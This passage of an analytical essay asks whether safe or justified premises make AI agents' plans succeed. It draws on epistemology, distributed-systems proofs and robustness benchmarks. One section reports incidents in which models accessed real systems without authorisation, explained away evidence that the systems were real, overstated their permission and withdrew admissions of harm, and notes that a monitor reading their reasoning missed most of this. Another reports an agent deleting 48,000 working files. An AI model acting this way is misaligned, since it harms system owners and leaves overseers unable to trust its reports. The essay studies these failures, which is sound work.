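A conflict between an agent's belief and its self-assessment doesn't show which of them should change. Suppose another agent concludes that a company paid an invoice twice because two entries share an identifier, although identifiers in that ledger aren't unique. Its self-assessment is rightly negative, but the agent keeps the conclusion anyway. This agent needs to give up its belief, while the dissociated one needs a better-informed self-assessment. Training an agent so that its beliefs and self-assessments agree could therefore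 change the wrong one. It might also produce a self-assessment that is positive about whatever the agent already believes, which Agolli calls an *echo*. Agolli proposes instead that a negative self-assessment should always lead the agent to scrutinise the belief, but should force the agent to withdraw it only if there is evidence that this improves its judgement in the disputed cases.

Nobody has yet shown that a current system is dissociated. Agolli cites an experiment by Orgad and colleagues in which a classifier that read a model's internal states spotted the model's wrong answers better than the model did when asked, scoring 0.85 to the model's 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. But that experiment measured whether answers were correct, and an agent can reach a correct answer by bad reasoning. There is more direct evidence that self-criticism can do harm. Agolli reports that when Huang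 and colleagues (2024) asked models to review their own answers without outside feedback, the models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

### What a record of grounds can certify

An internalist wants an agent to have grounds that it can present, and the obvious way to build such an agent is to make it record them. *Epistemic Architecture of Accountable Artificial Agents* (Kim, 2026) proposes an architecture for this. The architecture is based on a design from *Bridging Symbolic Control and Neural Reasoning in LLM Agents* (Kim, 2025) that keeps retrieval, reasoning, control, action and memory separate.

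In the 2026 version, an agent may accept a proposition for one of three reasons: a tool observed it, a person with the right authority judged it true, or it comes from documents that passed a relevance test. A *Grounding Principle* fixes the basis for each episode of reasoning at the start of the turn, to keep the agent from reasoning in a circle. Each way of accepting a proposition has three stages. Roughly, the *horizon* is everything the agent could consider, *warrant* determines what it may admit, and *commitment* is what it then relies on.

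*Pool-Gated Retrieval* (2026) implements the document route in working software. A broad search collects up to 20 candidate documents. A language model then commits those it judges relevant to the question, with a written reason, or else declares a "knowledge gap". The software instructs the model to base its answer only on the committed documents. The record for each document includes its content, its source, the search that found it, a similarity score and the time.

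The published test of Pool-Gated Retrieval used one question, which asked for the graduate employment rates of two fictional colleges. The six invented documents supplied with it gave only one of the rates, 88%. Both Pool-Gated Retrieval and an ordinary retrieval system using the same model reported that figure and flagged the other as missing, but only Pool-Gated Retrieval logged that it had searched for the second rate and not found it. That entry would help an investigator, but the test gives no evidence that the method leads to truer premises.

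For the backup agent, a record like this would show which report the agent read, when it read it and where the report came from. That would be enough to catch an agent that had only asked a "backup expert", but not to tell variant A from variant C, because a working tool and a faulty one would leave the same entry. In variant B, the record would help only if it included the time the frozen page was last refreshed. In variant D, the agent would have no grounds to record.

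A record can prove that an agent had certain grounds, but not that the source was right or could not easily have been wrong. It also doesn't prove that the agent relied on those grounds, because a model writes the reasons in the record, and those reasons may differ from what produced its choice.

The record can also contain new mistakes. In *Pool-Gated Retrieval*, one failed search is enough to "confirm" that information is missing. A backup agent that searched its logs for errors once, using the wrong term, could record that no log mentioned any and treat this as a good sign. The method also has a problem by Romanchuk and Bondar's standard, because a language model decides what has warrant. This seems less serious to me, since the model selects documents and doesn't add claims of its own. The method is also new. *Evidence-Obligation Pool-Gated Retrieval* (2026), published about six weeks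 later, reports that a version that stayed stable over several rounds of retrieval had been hard to achieve.

*SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) considers what else might be true instead of judging how well a premise is supported. Its system lists several "plausible worlds", removes those that the evidence makes too unlikely, and allows an action only if it would be harmless in every remaining world. If the action would be harmful in one of them, the system looks for an easy check that would rule that world out. In the paper's example, an agent remembers that a folder holds temporary files, but the folder may since have become a link to shared results, so the agent checks for a link before deleting anything.

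This resembles the strict version of safety, with plausible worlds in place of nearby cases. It is even closer to Henning's norm of relying on p only if it *must* be that p, because the plausible worlds are those that the agent's information leaves open. Akewar and Ranjan prove that the chance of an unsafe action is at most

β + (1 − β)α,

where β is the chance that the true world was never on the list, and α is the highest acceptable chance of wrongly removing it when it was. They tested the system in a simulator that always put the true world on the list, with α set at 5%. It took an unsafe action in 2.6% of episodes, compared with 41.2% for an agent that acted on the single most plausible world. Outside a simulator, nobody knows β, and the guarantee is only as good as the list.

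### Models that thought they were in a simulation

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The incidents are unusually useful here because Anthropic published so much detail about what the models assumed.

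Claude Mythos 5 assumed that everything it reached was part of a simulation. At first it had a good reason, because the people running the test had told it so. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company's first account, the model later gave two more reasons. It didn't recognise the authorities that vouched for its connections, although they were genuine. It also took the systems' 2026 dates as a sign that somebody had staged the systems, although the year was in fact 2026.

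The model kept encountering evidence against its premise that it was in a simulation. Early on, it wrote that one site's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet", but one step later it was fairly confident in the premise again. From then on, it treated realistic details as signs of an elaborate exercise and never systematically tested whether they were.

Anthropic showed each tool output from this run, on its own, to separate copies of the same model. The copies read 79% of the outputs as signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly read them that way in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed whether the system was real in the remaining 27%.

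This suggests that a second model's opinion can be useful even when it brings no new observations. The copies were the same kind of generator, looking at evidence the model already had, and they read it much better because they hadn't spent hours building on the opposite conclusion. Anthropic also found that a second judge can easily lose this advantage. A monitor that read the model's reasoning as well as its actions flagged about 1% of the actions, but the same monitor flagged about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning.

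The other models took different things as given, or had different grounds:

- An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, and decided that it was a sealed replica. Some of the evidence did point that way, such as replies that seemed to come back too fast. But a separate copy of the model read 66% of the evidence as signs of a real system, compared with 31% during the run. The model stopped when it recognised a real company's name. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays.
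- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real. It took it as given that the target was part of the exercise, because it could reach the target from the exercise network and the name was nearly the same as that of the fictional company in its task. When asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75% of the time. When asked who had granted it, it always conceded that it had none.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 assumed that the machines it found belonged to the exercise. It considered that they might belong to somebody else in about 1% of its written reasoning.

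By September, Anthropic had concluded that biased reasoning was behind the belief that the systems were simulated. At first sight, it looks clearly justified but false, like the belief in variant C, in which a reliable tool wrongly reported a complete backup. Anthropic came close to describing it that way in July, when it called the belief "arguably" reasonable.

The premises were false, so they were never safe truths. Whether Mythos 5's premise was justified depends on when we ask. When it first reached the real internet, at about action 30 of 1,881, an internalist and a reliabilist could both have accepted its premise, since what testers say about a test is usually true. The premise is hard to defend after about action 80, by which point Mythos 5 had noticed strong evidence against it and explained that evidence away. A reliabilist should also object to this method, because hardly any evidence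 can correct a model that treats every sign of reality as proof of a good simulation. Safe truth and justification therefore lead to the same verdict for most of the run. Opus 4.7's premise was weak from the start, because being able to reach a system is a poor reason for thinking you have permission to attack it.

Mythos 5 also may not have been acting on the premise it stated. Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, and added evidence that the systems were real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went on acting outside the test environment in about 45% of replays with or without that evidence. It abandoned its original route only when Anthropic inserted a plain statement that the host was on the public internet. A belief, in the functional sense, guides action,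 so if a model can come to doubt a premise without acting any differently, something else must be partly guiding what it does.

The same method gives a clearer answer for Opus 4.7. Adding more evidence that the target was real made almost no difference. The model engaged the target in 67% of replays with the added evidence and 69% without it. A notice on the system refusing access reduced this to 23%, and a note from the operator prohibiting access reduced it to zero. So Opus 4.7 was acting on the premise that it had permission. An investigator who relied only on a model's written reasoning could easily judge the wrong premise, and Anthropic now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what its models believed based on what they said.

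Mythos 5 sometimes admitted a small chance of real harm. When Anthropic then asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and said that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or did less in only 7%. Its self-assessment changed to fit its conclusion, which matches Agolli's echo rather than akrasia in Agolli's sense. Anthropic found much less biased reasoning of this kind in two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, though it hadn't disappeared.

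### A premise nobody wrote down

Claude Code deleted 48,000 working files after mistaking folders that pointed to them for copies. That case did not involve security, and the agent failed in a different way. It seems never to have questioned whether the folders were copies, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that it explained away evidence that they weren't.

This case separates the standards somewhat better than Anthropic's does. The premise was false, so it wasn't a safe truth. A reliabilist could still call it justified until the deletion, because the contents of a test copy are usually copies too, and ten earlier jobs had gone well. An internalist would find it harder to identify the agent's grounds, because the agent may never have put the premise into words. The developer's simpler complaint is that the agent could have checked what kind of folders they were before deleting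 them.

A record of grounds wouldn't have helped much, because it would have listed the task, the folder and the command but not a premise that nobody had stated. Akewar and Ranjan's system would have required a check only if its list of plausible worlds had included "these folders are pointers". A careful designer might have included that possibility, since Akewar and Ranjan's own example has a very similar one. Otherwise the agent would have had to think of it during the clean-up.

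## What can be proved about true premises and successful plans?

If everything a plan depends on is true, the plan works. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, used this idea in the 1920s to explain what beliefs are about, and J. T. Whyte developed it in 1990 into an approach philosophers call *success semantics*. According to *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated* (Dokic and Engel 2004), a belief's truth conditions are the conditions that guarantee the success of an action based on it, whatever the believer wants. For example, some state of the backup agent might lead it to delete the originals when it wants disk space and to skip a second backup when it wants to save time. If both choices turn out well exactly when the backup is complete, we have reason to say that the state represents the backup as complete.

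We can use the link between truth and success without accepting this theory of what beliefs are about. Call a plan's premises *sufficient* if the agent reaches its goal whenever they are all true and the agent carries out the plan. An agent that carries out a plan with sufficient, true premises will succeed, however it arrived at them. Suppose an agent wants to free disk space without losing any files, and it trusts a status page that shows the backup is complete. The page is frozen, but the backup happens to be complete that night. The agent frees the disk without losing a file, just as it would have after a live check.

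So safety makes no difference to whether a single run succeeds, but it matters for whether the success would recur. If the premises are true and sufficient in every nearby case in which the agent acts on them, the plan succeeds in all of those cases, because the argument about tonight applies to each one.

### What the premises leave out

It is hard to make the premises sufficient. Dokic and Engel discuss Robert Brandom's objection that ignorance can ruin a plan as easily as error. For example, someone reaches for a glass of water that is glued to the table. All their beliefs about the glass may be true, but they probably had no belief about glue. John Perry adds that drinking from a glass depends on gravity, which few people think about when they drink.

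The backup agent can fail in the same way. Suppose the backup is complete and the agent deletes the originals, but another program still has them open. A Unix-like system does not release a deleted file's space while a program has the file open, so the disk stays full. The agent had no false belief about open files because it had never considered them.

Dokic and Engel reply that most of the relevant beliefs are implicit. The person's experience of acting would justify these beliefs if the person formed them. This is plausible for somebody who has lifted thousands of glasses, but less so for an agent on an unfamiliar server. We could instead add the premise that nothing else will go wrong. The premises would then always be sufficient, but nobody could use them to check whether the plan would work.

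### The Knowledge of Preconditions principle

A result from computer science shows what an agent needs if it is *never* to act on a false premise. Moses (2016) calls it the Knowledge of Preconditions principle in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*. The principle uses a definition of knowledge common in work on networks of computers.

A *run* is one possible history of the whole system, and R is the set of runs we count as possible. The agent's *local state* at a given moment is the information it can use to choose an action. For an agent built on a language model, this is roughly the model and the text it is working from. The agent *knows* that c if, in every run in R, c is true at every moment when the agent has the same local state as it has now.

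The principle then states:

*If an agent performs an action only when c is true, and its local state fixes whether it performs the action, then it performs the action only when it knows that c.*

To prove this for the backup agent, suppose that it deletes the originals at some moment without knowing that the backup is complete. By the definition of knowledge, R contains a moment when the agent has the same local state but the backup is incomplete. The local state determines what the agent does, so it deletes the originals then too. This contradicts the assumption that it deletes them only when the backup is complete.

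Moses gives the example of a cash machine that must pay only customers with enough money in their accounts. Alice has plenty of money, but the machine has lost its connection to the bank, so it doesn't pay her. The bank's rule concerns only her balance, but a machine that paid without knowing the balance would eventually break the rule. Similarly, if a status page shows the same text whether or not the backup finished, an agent that relies on that text alone cannot delete the originals on every night the backup finished and on no other night. However well it reasons, it would need different information to do that.

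This kind of knowledge closely resembles the strict version of safety, with R in place of the nearby cases. The principle already assumes something like safety, namely that the agent deletes only when the backup is complete and so, throughout R, never relies on a false premise when it deletes. This is Pelling's condition on assertion, applied to action. By the principle, the agent's local state must then be enough to rule out an incomplete backup.

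Knowledge in this sense requires no justification. Moses accepts that a light switch in the "off" position knows that the lamp is unlit. In the "on" position, it knows that the lamp is lit only if R contains no runs with a burnt-out bulb or a broken cord. By this definition, the agent with the dead status tool knows that the backup is complete if the hidden watcher repairs any failed backup in every run in R. It loses that knowledge if we add a run in which somebody has removed the watcher and the backup has failed. Pritchard would deny that the agent ever had knowledge, because the tool's report doesn't depend on the state of the backup. For an engineer, the more important question is which runs belong in R, which the principle doesn't determine.

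### When the agent's choices are random

A language model usually picks each word at random from a range of likely ones, so the same text may lead to a deletion in one run and a second query in another. The agent's local state therefore doesn't determine what it does, and the proof fails at the step where the agent "deletes the originals then too".

*Probably Approximately Knowing* (Zamir and Moses, 2020) extends the principle to random choices. The result requires the condition c to be independent of the agent's random choice, given the agent's local state. This holds whenever c is settled before the agent acts, as it is when c is that the backup is complete. It can fail when c concerns the choice itself. If an agent tosses a coin to decide whether to delete, "I am deleting" is true whenever it deletes, but its credence in that statement before the toss was only 0.5.

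When the independence condition holds, the agent's average credence in c when it acts equals the probability that c is true when it acts. In Zamir and Moses's example, Alice and Bob try to fire at the same moment, but each message between them has a 10% chance of getting lost, independently of the others. Alice sends Bob two messages and then fires whatever he replies. Bob fires if he receives at least one message, and he sends back "yes" or "no" to tell her whether he will. He fires with her 99% of the time. Her credence that he is firing is 1 if she receives a "yes", 0 if she receives a "no", and 0.99 if his reply gets lost. The average is

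0.891 × 1 + 0.009 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.99.

So Alice has an excellent record even though she sometimes fires when she is certain that Bob won't. If she didn't fire after a "no", her success rate would rise to about 99.9%. An operator who looked only at the 99% success rate could easily miss this fault.

Zamir and Moses also prove that if an agent is right with probability 1 − ε² when it acts, it must have a credence of at least 1 − ε on at least a fraction 1 − ε of those occasions. For example, if 99% of an agent's deletions follow a complete backup, its credence that the backup is complete must be at least 0.9 for at least 90% of them. "Credence" here means the probability that the agent's local state supports, which might be quite different from the number a language model would report when asked.

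### A premise that depends on the agent's own action

Some premises are true only because of what the agent is about to do. Halpern and Moses (2018), in *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming*, illustrate the problem with a sender that has to get one bit, a 0 or a 1, to a receiver. Suppose every message arrives after exactly five rounds. A sender that repeats the bit until it receives an acknowledgement sends it ten times. One that stops when it knows the bit has arrived sends it five times. Once should be enough, so it is natural to try this rule:

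*If you know that the receiver will eventually get the bit, do nothing. Otherwise, send it.*

No sender can follow this rule. If the sender is going to send the bit, it knows that the bit will arrive, so it should do nothing. If it is never going to send the bit, the bit won't arrive, so the sender should send it. The rule appeared in a draft of a textbook that Halpern and Moses were writing with two colleagues, and they took several months to notice the problem.

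Changing the test to "if I don't send the bit now, it will arrive" doesn't help if we read "if" as in elementary logic, where a conditional is true whenever its first part is false. While the sender is sending the bit, "I don't send the bit now" is false, so the conditional is true and, by this test, the sender should stop.

The counterfactual test that works is whether the bit would arrive *even if* the sender did nothing now. We judge this by considering runs that are the same up to this moment, in which the sender does nothing this round and everyone follows the program afterwards. Suppose the sender hasn't sent anything yet and plans to send the bit only in this round. The bit would not arrive if the sender did nothing, so the sender sends it. After that, the bit would arrive anyway, so the sender stops. Halpern and Moses prove that a program with this test gets the bit through, and that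 one message is enough if every message eventually arrives.

The test refers to runs that the program would never produce. If those runs counted as just as possible as the others, the sender would no longer know that it was following its own program. Halpern and Moses therefore rank runs by how unlikely they are and replace knowledge with belief, which depends only on the most likely runs that fit the agent's local state. As long as everyone follows the program, belief in this sense matches knowledge as defined earlier.

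The backup agent can make the same mistake with a premise that passes every test so far. Suppose its instructions allow it to delete the originals if at least one complete copy of the files exists. That premise is true, because the originals are a complete copy. It is also safe and justified, and the agent knows it in Moses's sense. But if there is no backup, deleting the originals makes the premise false. The agent needs to know that a complete copy would still exist if it deleted the originals.

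Halpern and Moses's way of choosing runs suits this question because it keeps the past fixed and changes only the agent's action. It would be a poor test of whether the agent was right by luck, because testing for luck also requires looking at cases that diverged earlier.

### Twenty premises

Proofs about premises that are true in *every* run don't tell us what to expect when they are true in nearly every run. Suppose a plan has 20 premises, all of them necessary, and each is true in 98% of nearby runs. If their errors are independent, all 20 are true together in

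0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

of the runs. An agent whose premises each look nearly certain would fail a third of the time. With 50 premises, it would succeed in only 36% of runs.

Checks help a great deal. If the agent catches and repairs 75% of the errors in each premise, the error rate falls from 2% to 0.5%, and the plan succeeds in

0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.90

of the runs. To succeed in 99% of them, the agent would need each premise to be true in about 99.95%.

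Errors in real systems often have shared causes, which can raise or lower the plan's success rate. Suppose half of each premise's errors come from one fault, such as a broken status service, that makes all 20 premises false together. The plan then succeeds more often than it would with independent errors, because many of the errors fall in the same runs. It would succeed in only 60% of runs if the errors never overlapped, and in 98% if they always coincided.

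Shared causes do harm when they affect both a premise and its check. If the agent checks the backup by querying the same service that gave it the wrong answer, it will probably get that answer again. The last row of the table assumes that the checks miss half of each premise's errors for this reason and catch 75% of the rest.

| How errors arise | Success without checks | Success with checks |
|---|---|---|
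| All independent | 67% | 90% |
| Half come from one fault that affects all 20 premises, which the checks miss | 81% | 94% |
| Independent between premises, but the checks share the cause of half | 67% | 78% |

Alice's second message in Zamir and Moses's example helps for the same reason as an independent check. It reduces the chance that Bob hears nothing from 10% to 1% only because the losses are independent. If one fault blocked both messages, the chance would stay at 10%.

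The second row of the table also leaves out a problem for an operator with many agents. If they all depend on the same status service, a fault that occurs one night in 100 will mislead all of them that night. Their average success rate doesn't show that these failures happen together.

### From performance back to the agent

These arguments go from an agent's premises to its success, but two papers from Google DeepMind start from success and derive what the agent must have learned. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that performs well across many changes to its environment. Its *regret* is how far its expected utility falls short of the best it could have achieved. They prove that if the agent has no regret under every change in a large set, its choices are enough to reconstruct the causes and probabilities of everything that affects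 its utility. If its regret is small, the reconstruction is approximate and may leave out weak causes.

A simplified example shows how this works. Take the earlier case in which deleting the originals beats doing nothing once the probability of a complete backup is above about 0.98. Suppose testers guarantee a complete backup on a randomly chosen share q of nights and tell the agent only the value of q. On the other nights, the backup is complete with probability r. The agent should delete when

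q + (1 − q)r > 0.98.

If the agent starts deleting once q reaches 0.6, we can work out that r is about 0.95 without asking the agent about it. Richens and Everitt prove their result by finding switching points like this for mixtures of changes to every relevant variable.

The reconstruction includes the direction of causation. Records alone may not show whether a status report depends on the backup or the backup depends on the report, but an agent has to distinguish the two to cope when either one changes. Temp got the direction wrong when he thought his broken thermometer responded to the room, so he would do badly if somebody turned off the heating.

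The theorem rests on the demanding assumptions that the agent copes with all mixtures of these changes and that its decision doesn't alter the environment that determines its utility. A single choice about whether to delete can meet the second assumption, but a plan can't if each tool call changes the environment for the next. *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, which *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites, addresses decisions that do affect the environment, as its title indicates.

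Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, allow the agent's actions to change the environment, and vary its goals instead. An agent must achieve every goal made up of at most n steps with a probability at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They prove that its choices then reveal the probability P of each outcome of each action, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

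In the proof, the agent faces a series of choices between two incompatible goals, and the points where it switches from one to the other give estimates of the probabilities. Longer goals reveal more about these probabilities, but an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action need not have learned any of them, even if it performs perfectly.

The guarantee is weak for rare failures. Suppose a backup job finishes with probability 0.98, and δ is 0.1. Even if the agent can handle goals of 101 steps, the possible error is about 0.021, so the theorem allows for an agent that acts as if the job were certain to finish. The agent would have to handle goals of about 440 steps to reduce the possible error to 0.01. An agent can therefore be very capable without learning about the rare failures that make its premises unsafe.

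The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its environment and never chooses at random. The backup agent sees a status report, not the disk. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves related results for agents that choose at random, see only part of their environment and perform well only on average. One result concerns memory. Suppose the agent read earlier that the status page had stopped refreshing, but dropped this detail when it shortened its notes. Its notes may be the same as on a night when the page was working. If the right decisions on the two nights are opposite, the agent must do badly on at least one of them.

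But Nayebi notes that to perform well, an agent needs to make only the distinctions its tasks test. If none of the tasks includes a frozen page, a perfect score is no reason to think the agent takes refresh times into account. Richens and colleagues add that their theorem concerns information in the agent's choices. It doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. So none of these theorems shows that a capable agent's premises are justified, or safe in cases the theorem doesn't cover.

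### Scoring safety and success on the same cases

Anyone testing whether safe premises lead to successful plans has to avoid circularity. Suppose a deletion counts as a success if and only if the backup is complete. Then in the earlier 1,000 runs, each tool's safety score (990/1,000 for the stuck tool and 980/981 for the live one) is also the success rate of its deletions. An experimenter who compared many tools this way would find a perfect correlation between safety and success, but only because both numbers measure the same thing.

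The link is weaker if we count success differently. Suppose the agent succeeds only when it frees the disk without losing any files. It then succeeds in 990 of the 1,000 runs with the stuck tool and 980 with the live tool, because the live tool sometimes leaves the disk full needlessly. The tool with the safer premises therefore has the lower success rate. If success means only that no files are lost, the live tool does better, with 999 successes to the stuck tool's 990.

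Richens and colleagues describe a similar risk in research that looks inside models. Researchers sometimes alter a model's internal representation of the world and conclude that it has a world model if its behaviour changes to match. But by Richens and Everitt's theorem, an agent that adapts well to such changes must already have a causal model. Assuming that the agent adapts is therefore close to assuming that it has a world model.

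A fairer test would score safety on one set of changes and success on another. Testers could measure how often the agent's premises were true when they varied the timing and wording of status reports, and how often its plans succeeded on different disks with different backup software. The agent could do well on the first measure and badly on the second, so a correlation between them would be informative. The two sets must also differ in the causes that matter, such as whether the hidden watcher is running.

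## Does robustness predict success in tool-using plans?

Many published experiments measure the "robustness" of language models and agents, but researchers use that word for at least four quantities, and only one of them is the safety of a premise. An experiment on robustness therefore does not necessarily show whether safe premises lead to successful plans.

### Four things called robustness

The four quantities differ in what changes from one case to the next and in what the tester scores.

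| Quantity | What changes between cases | What the tester scores |
|---|---|---|
| Belief stability | Wording, context or pressure | Whether the answer stays the same |
| Safety of a premise | Anything that could easily have gone differently, including the fact itself | Whether the premise is true wherever the agent holds it |
| Task robustness | The task, tools or information, in ways the tester chooses | Whether the agent still succeeds |
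| Consistency across runs | Only the model's random choices | Whether the outcome is the same |

A false belief can be perfectly stable. Suppose a third of the files are missing from a backup, but the agent insists that the backup is complete however testers word the question and whatever else they show it. The agent deletes the originals in every run, so its behavior is consistent too. Conversely, a safe premise can be unstable, as when an agent abandons a correct belief after reading an old error message.

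Task robustness can come from the plan rather than the premises. If the agent moves the originals to a spare disk for a week before deleting them, its plan will still work on many nights when it was wrong about the backup. And even if its premise about the backup is safe, deleting the files won't free any space while another program still has them open.

Testers can easily mistake consistency for safety, because they measure both over many cases. If they run the agent a hundred times against the same frozen status page, and the backup happens to be complete each time, the agent will succeed every time through the same luck. Those runs vary the model's random choices but never test the dangerous case, in which the backup is incomplete.

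### Do stable answers tend to be true?

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, began with 995 questions that Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, its accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. For example, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, until it saw other agents agree on Jacob Palis. Agreement between repeated answers is a common test of how sure a model is, but here it poorly predicted whether the model would keep its answers when given misleading context.

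Xu and colleagues suspected that an answer would hold up better if the model also knew related facts. They collected 2,000 facts that don't change over time, each with about eight related questions, and gave the model a score for each fact:

S = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m),

where p is the share of attempts in which the model got the fact itself right, and p₁ to pₘ are the shares for the m related questions. If it always gets the fact right but manages only 0.9 and 0.4 on two related questions, S is 0.6.

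The researchers then tried to change the model's answers with remarks from other agents or with documents from more and less reputable sources. They used only facts that the model had got right every time, and compared the 35% with the highest scores to the 35% with the lowest. Under pressure from other agents, Qwen2.5-32B lost 16.0% of its accuracy on the high-scoring facts and 25.7% on the low-scoring ones. The gap was about as large in the other three models. Telling a model to reason step by step sometimes made it easier to mislead, while asking it to reconsider its answer nearly always helped.

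The score depends on answering the related questions correctly, so a perfectly consistent set of false beliefs would score zero. The experiment therefore shows that a model keeps a true answer more reliably when it gets more of the related questions right, but not that the answers it keeps are more likely to be true.

The same team also taught Qwen2.5-32B 100 facts that it had mostly got wrong, using paraphrased questions and answers. The model's accuracy on plain questions rose to 92.4%, but under pressure it averaged only 30.9%. Xu and colleagues cite several earlier studies, including one by Slocum and colleagues (2025), for the general finding that beliefs from later training are more brittle than those from pre-training. They then trained the model further to give the same answers with or without distracting text before the question, which raised its accuracy under pressure to 60.6%.

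That last stage trained the model toward its own earlier answers, so the training would work just as well on false ones. Xu and colleagues warn that someone could use the method to make a model hold on to false information despite evidence against it. This is the clearest sign in these studies that stability and truth are separate, since a developer can make a model's answers more stable without making them more accurate.

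In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested 21 open models on statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. Each model judged a true statement, such as one placing the city of Surat in India, to be true, false or neither. It then judged the statement again after reading 100 others that were neither true nor false of the real world. Some came from fiction, such as one placing Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean, and some were about invented places such as Norminsk. They counted a *retraction* whenever a model stopped accepting a true statement it had accepted before.

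The invented statements generally caused more retractions than the fictional ones, and models often retracted more than half of the truths they had accepted. Dies and colleagues link the difference to familiarity, since the models' training data probably included the fictional places. The difference was clearest in the models' answers and less clear when a simple classifier read their internal states. Some retractions may not have been losses of belief. After a hundred sentences about places that don't exist, a model might reasonably answer "neither" because the context suggests that this is the expected answer. Retractions also concern only true statements, so they don't measure how firmly the models held their false beliefs.

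Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, looked for stability inside the models. They put 4,411 factual and mathematical questions to 16 models, varying the wording, format, context and language to make 76,766 queries. They recorded each model's internal state just before it answered. A change of language shifts the state for every question, so they removed these shared shifts before measuring how far each question's state had moved. They divided this movement by the typical distance between the states of two questions of the same kind to get a ratio, d. Stability is roughly 1/(1 + d), so a question whose state moves by that typical distance scores 0.5.

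Stability predicted accuracy within a model, among questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form. When Shi and colleagues asked these questions in a way that hadn't counted towards the stability score, Qwen2.5-7B got 83.8% of its more stable questions right and 66.3% of its less stable ones. The relationship did not hold between models. Qwen2.5-32B was more accurate than Qwen2.5-14B but less stable. In mathematics, the small Gemma-3-1B scored higher for stability than Qwen2.5-32B (0.684 against 0.565) but was right only 2.2% of the time, while Qwen2.5-32B was right 75.6% of the time.

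Starting from correct answers makes stability look more useful than it is. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 700 are right, and half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones are stable. Then 70% of both the stable and the unstable answers are right, so stability doesn't help us predict whether an answer is right. But if we look only at the 700 right answers, the stable ones will by definition stay right when we reword the question, and many of the others won't. Shi and colleagues' result comes from the same kind of selection, though it isn't true by definition, because they measured internal states rather than answers.

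These experiments also concern facts a model learned in training. The backup agent instead gets its premise from a report it has just read, and it should revise that premise if the next report is different. We want its belief to survive a change of wording or a confident remark from another agent, but not a failed check. A single stability score that combined these changes would reward an agent for ignoring evidence.

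### What happens when an agent's information goes wrong?

In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) measured task robustness on single tool calls. They ran seven models with 16 tools whose outputs were fixed, so that every task had one right answer. They then interfered at four points: the tools' names and descriptions, the user's request, the tool's output and the tool's execution. They applied each kind of interference at light, medium and heavy levels. Of the 15,456 results, 1,344 came from unaltered tasks.

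| What the testers altered | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.9% |
| Tool names and descriptions | 91.8% |
| The user's request | 77.3% |
| The running of the tool | 68.8% |
| The tool's output | 45.5% |

Altered outputs did the most damage to every model, and none of the seven reached 60% on them. This matters for premises because the backup agent gets the word "complete" from a tool's output. Combining two kinds of interference usually lowered success more than the more damaging kind did alone. With medium interference, success averaged 44.8% for the combinations and 62.1% for the more damaging kind in each.

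Zheng and colleagues conclude that success on unaltered tasks doesn't predict robustness. This is a fair description of how far scores fell, since three models completed every unaltered task but averaged only 70.6% to 76.6% on the altered ones. But the seven models ranked in nearly the same order on both sets of tasks, with a rank correlation of about 0.85. An operator choosing between them would have done quite well using their scores on unaltered tasks.

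The models succeeded only 14.2% of the time with the hardest altered outputs, which removed part of the evidence from the tool's reply, but this figure also needs some care. A human annotator who saw 60 of these replies could recover at least part of the right answer from 41 of them, but from only 7 of the 20 with heavy interference. The benchmark still required the original answer. Where the reply no longer supported that answer, this scoring is backwards for judging premises, because an agent that reported the gap would apparently fail, while one that made a lucky guess would pass.

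Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, measured task robustness on long tasks. They took 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, a set of professional jobs in banking, consulting and law, and 25 from Toolathlon, which covers everyday and professional software. They made 12 altered versions of each task, each changing one of four things: the user's message, the written procedures, the context carried over from earlier, or the description of the tools. Each change removed something necessary, added something irrelevant or put in something false. If they had removed something, the agent could still succeed by asking for it.

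All ten models did worse on the altered tasks. The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon. Scores on the unaltered tasks were a poorer guide to scores on the altered ones than in *ToolRobustBench*. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest score on the unaltered APEX-Agents tasks, 88.0, but dropped to 47.0 on the altered ones. Two other models both scored 64.0 on the unaltered tasks, but one lost almost three times as much as the other. More capable models tended to lose less, but with only ten models the trend could have been due to chance.

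The most damaging changes differed between the two benchmarks. On APEX-Agents, several kinds of change hurt performance, especially changes to the written procedures and irrelevant additions. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's message did far more harm than any other change. So an agent that copes well in one setting may not in another, and the ten models' rankings on the two benchmarks were largely unrelated.

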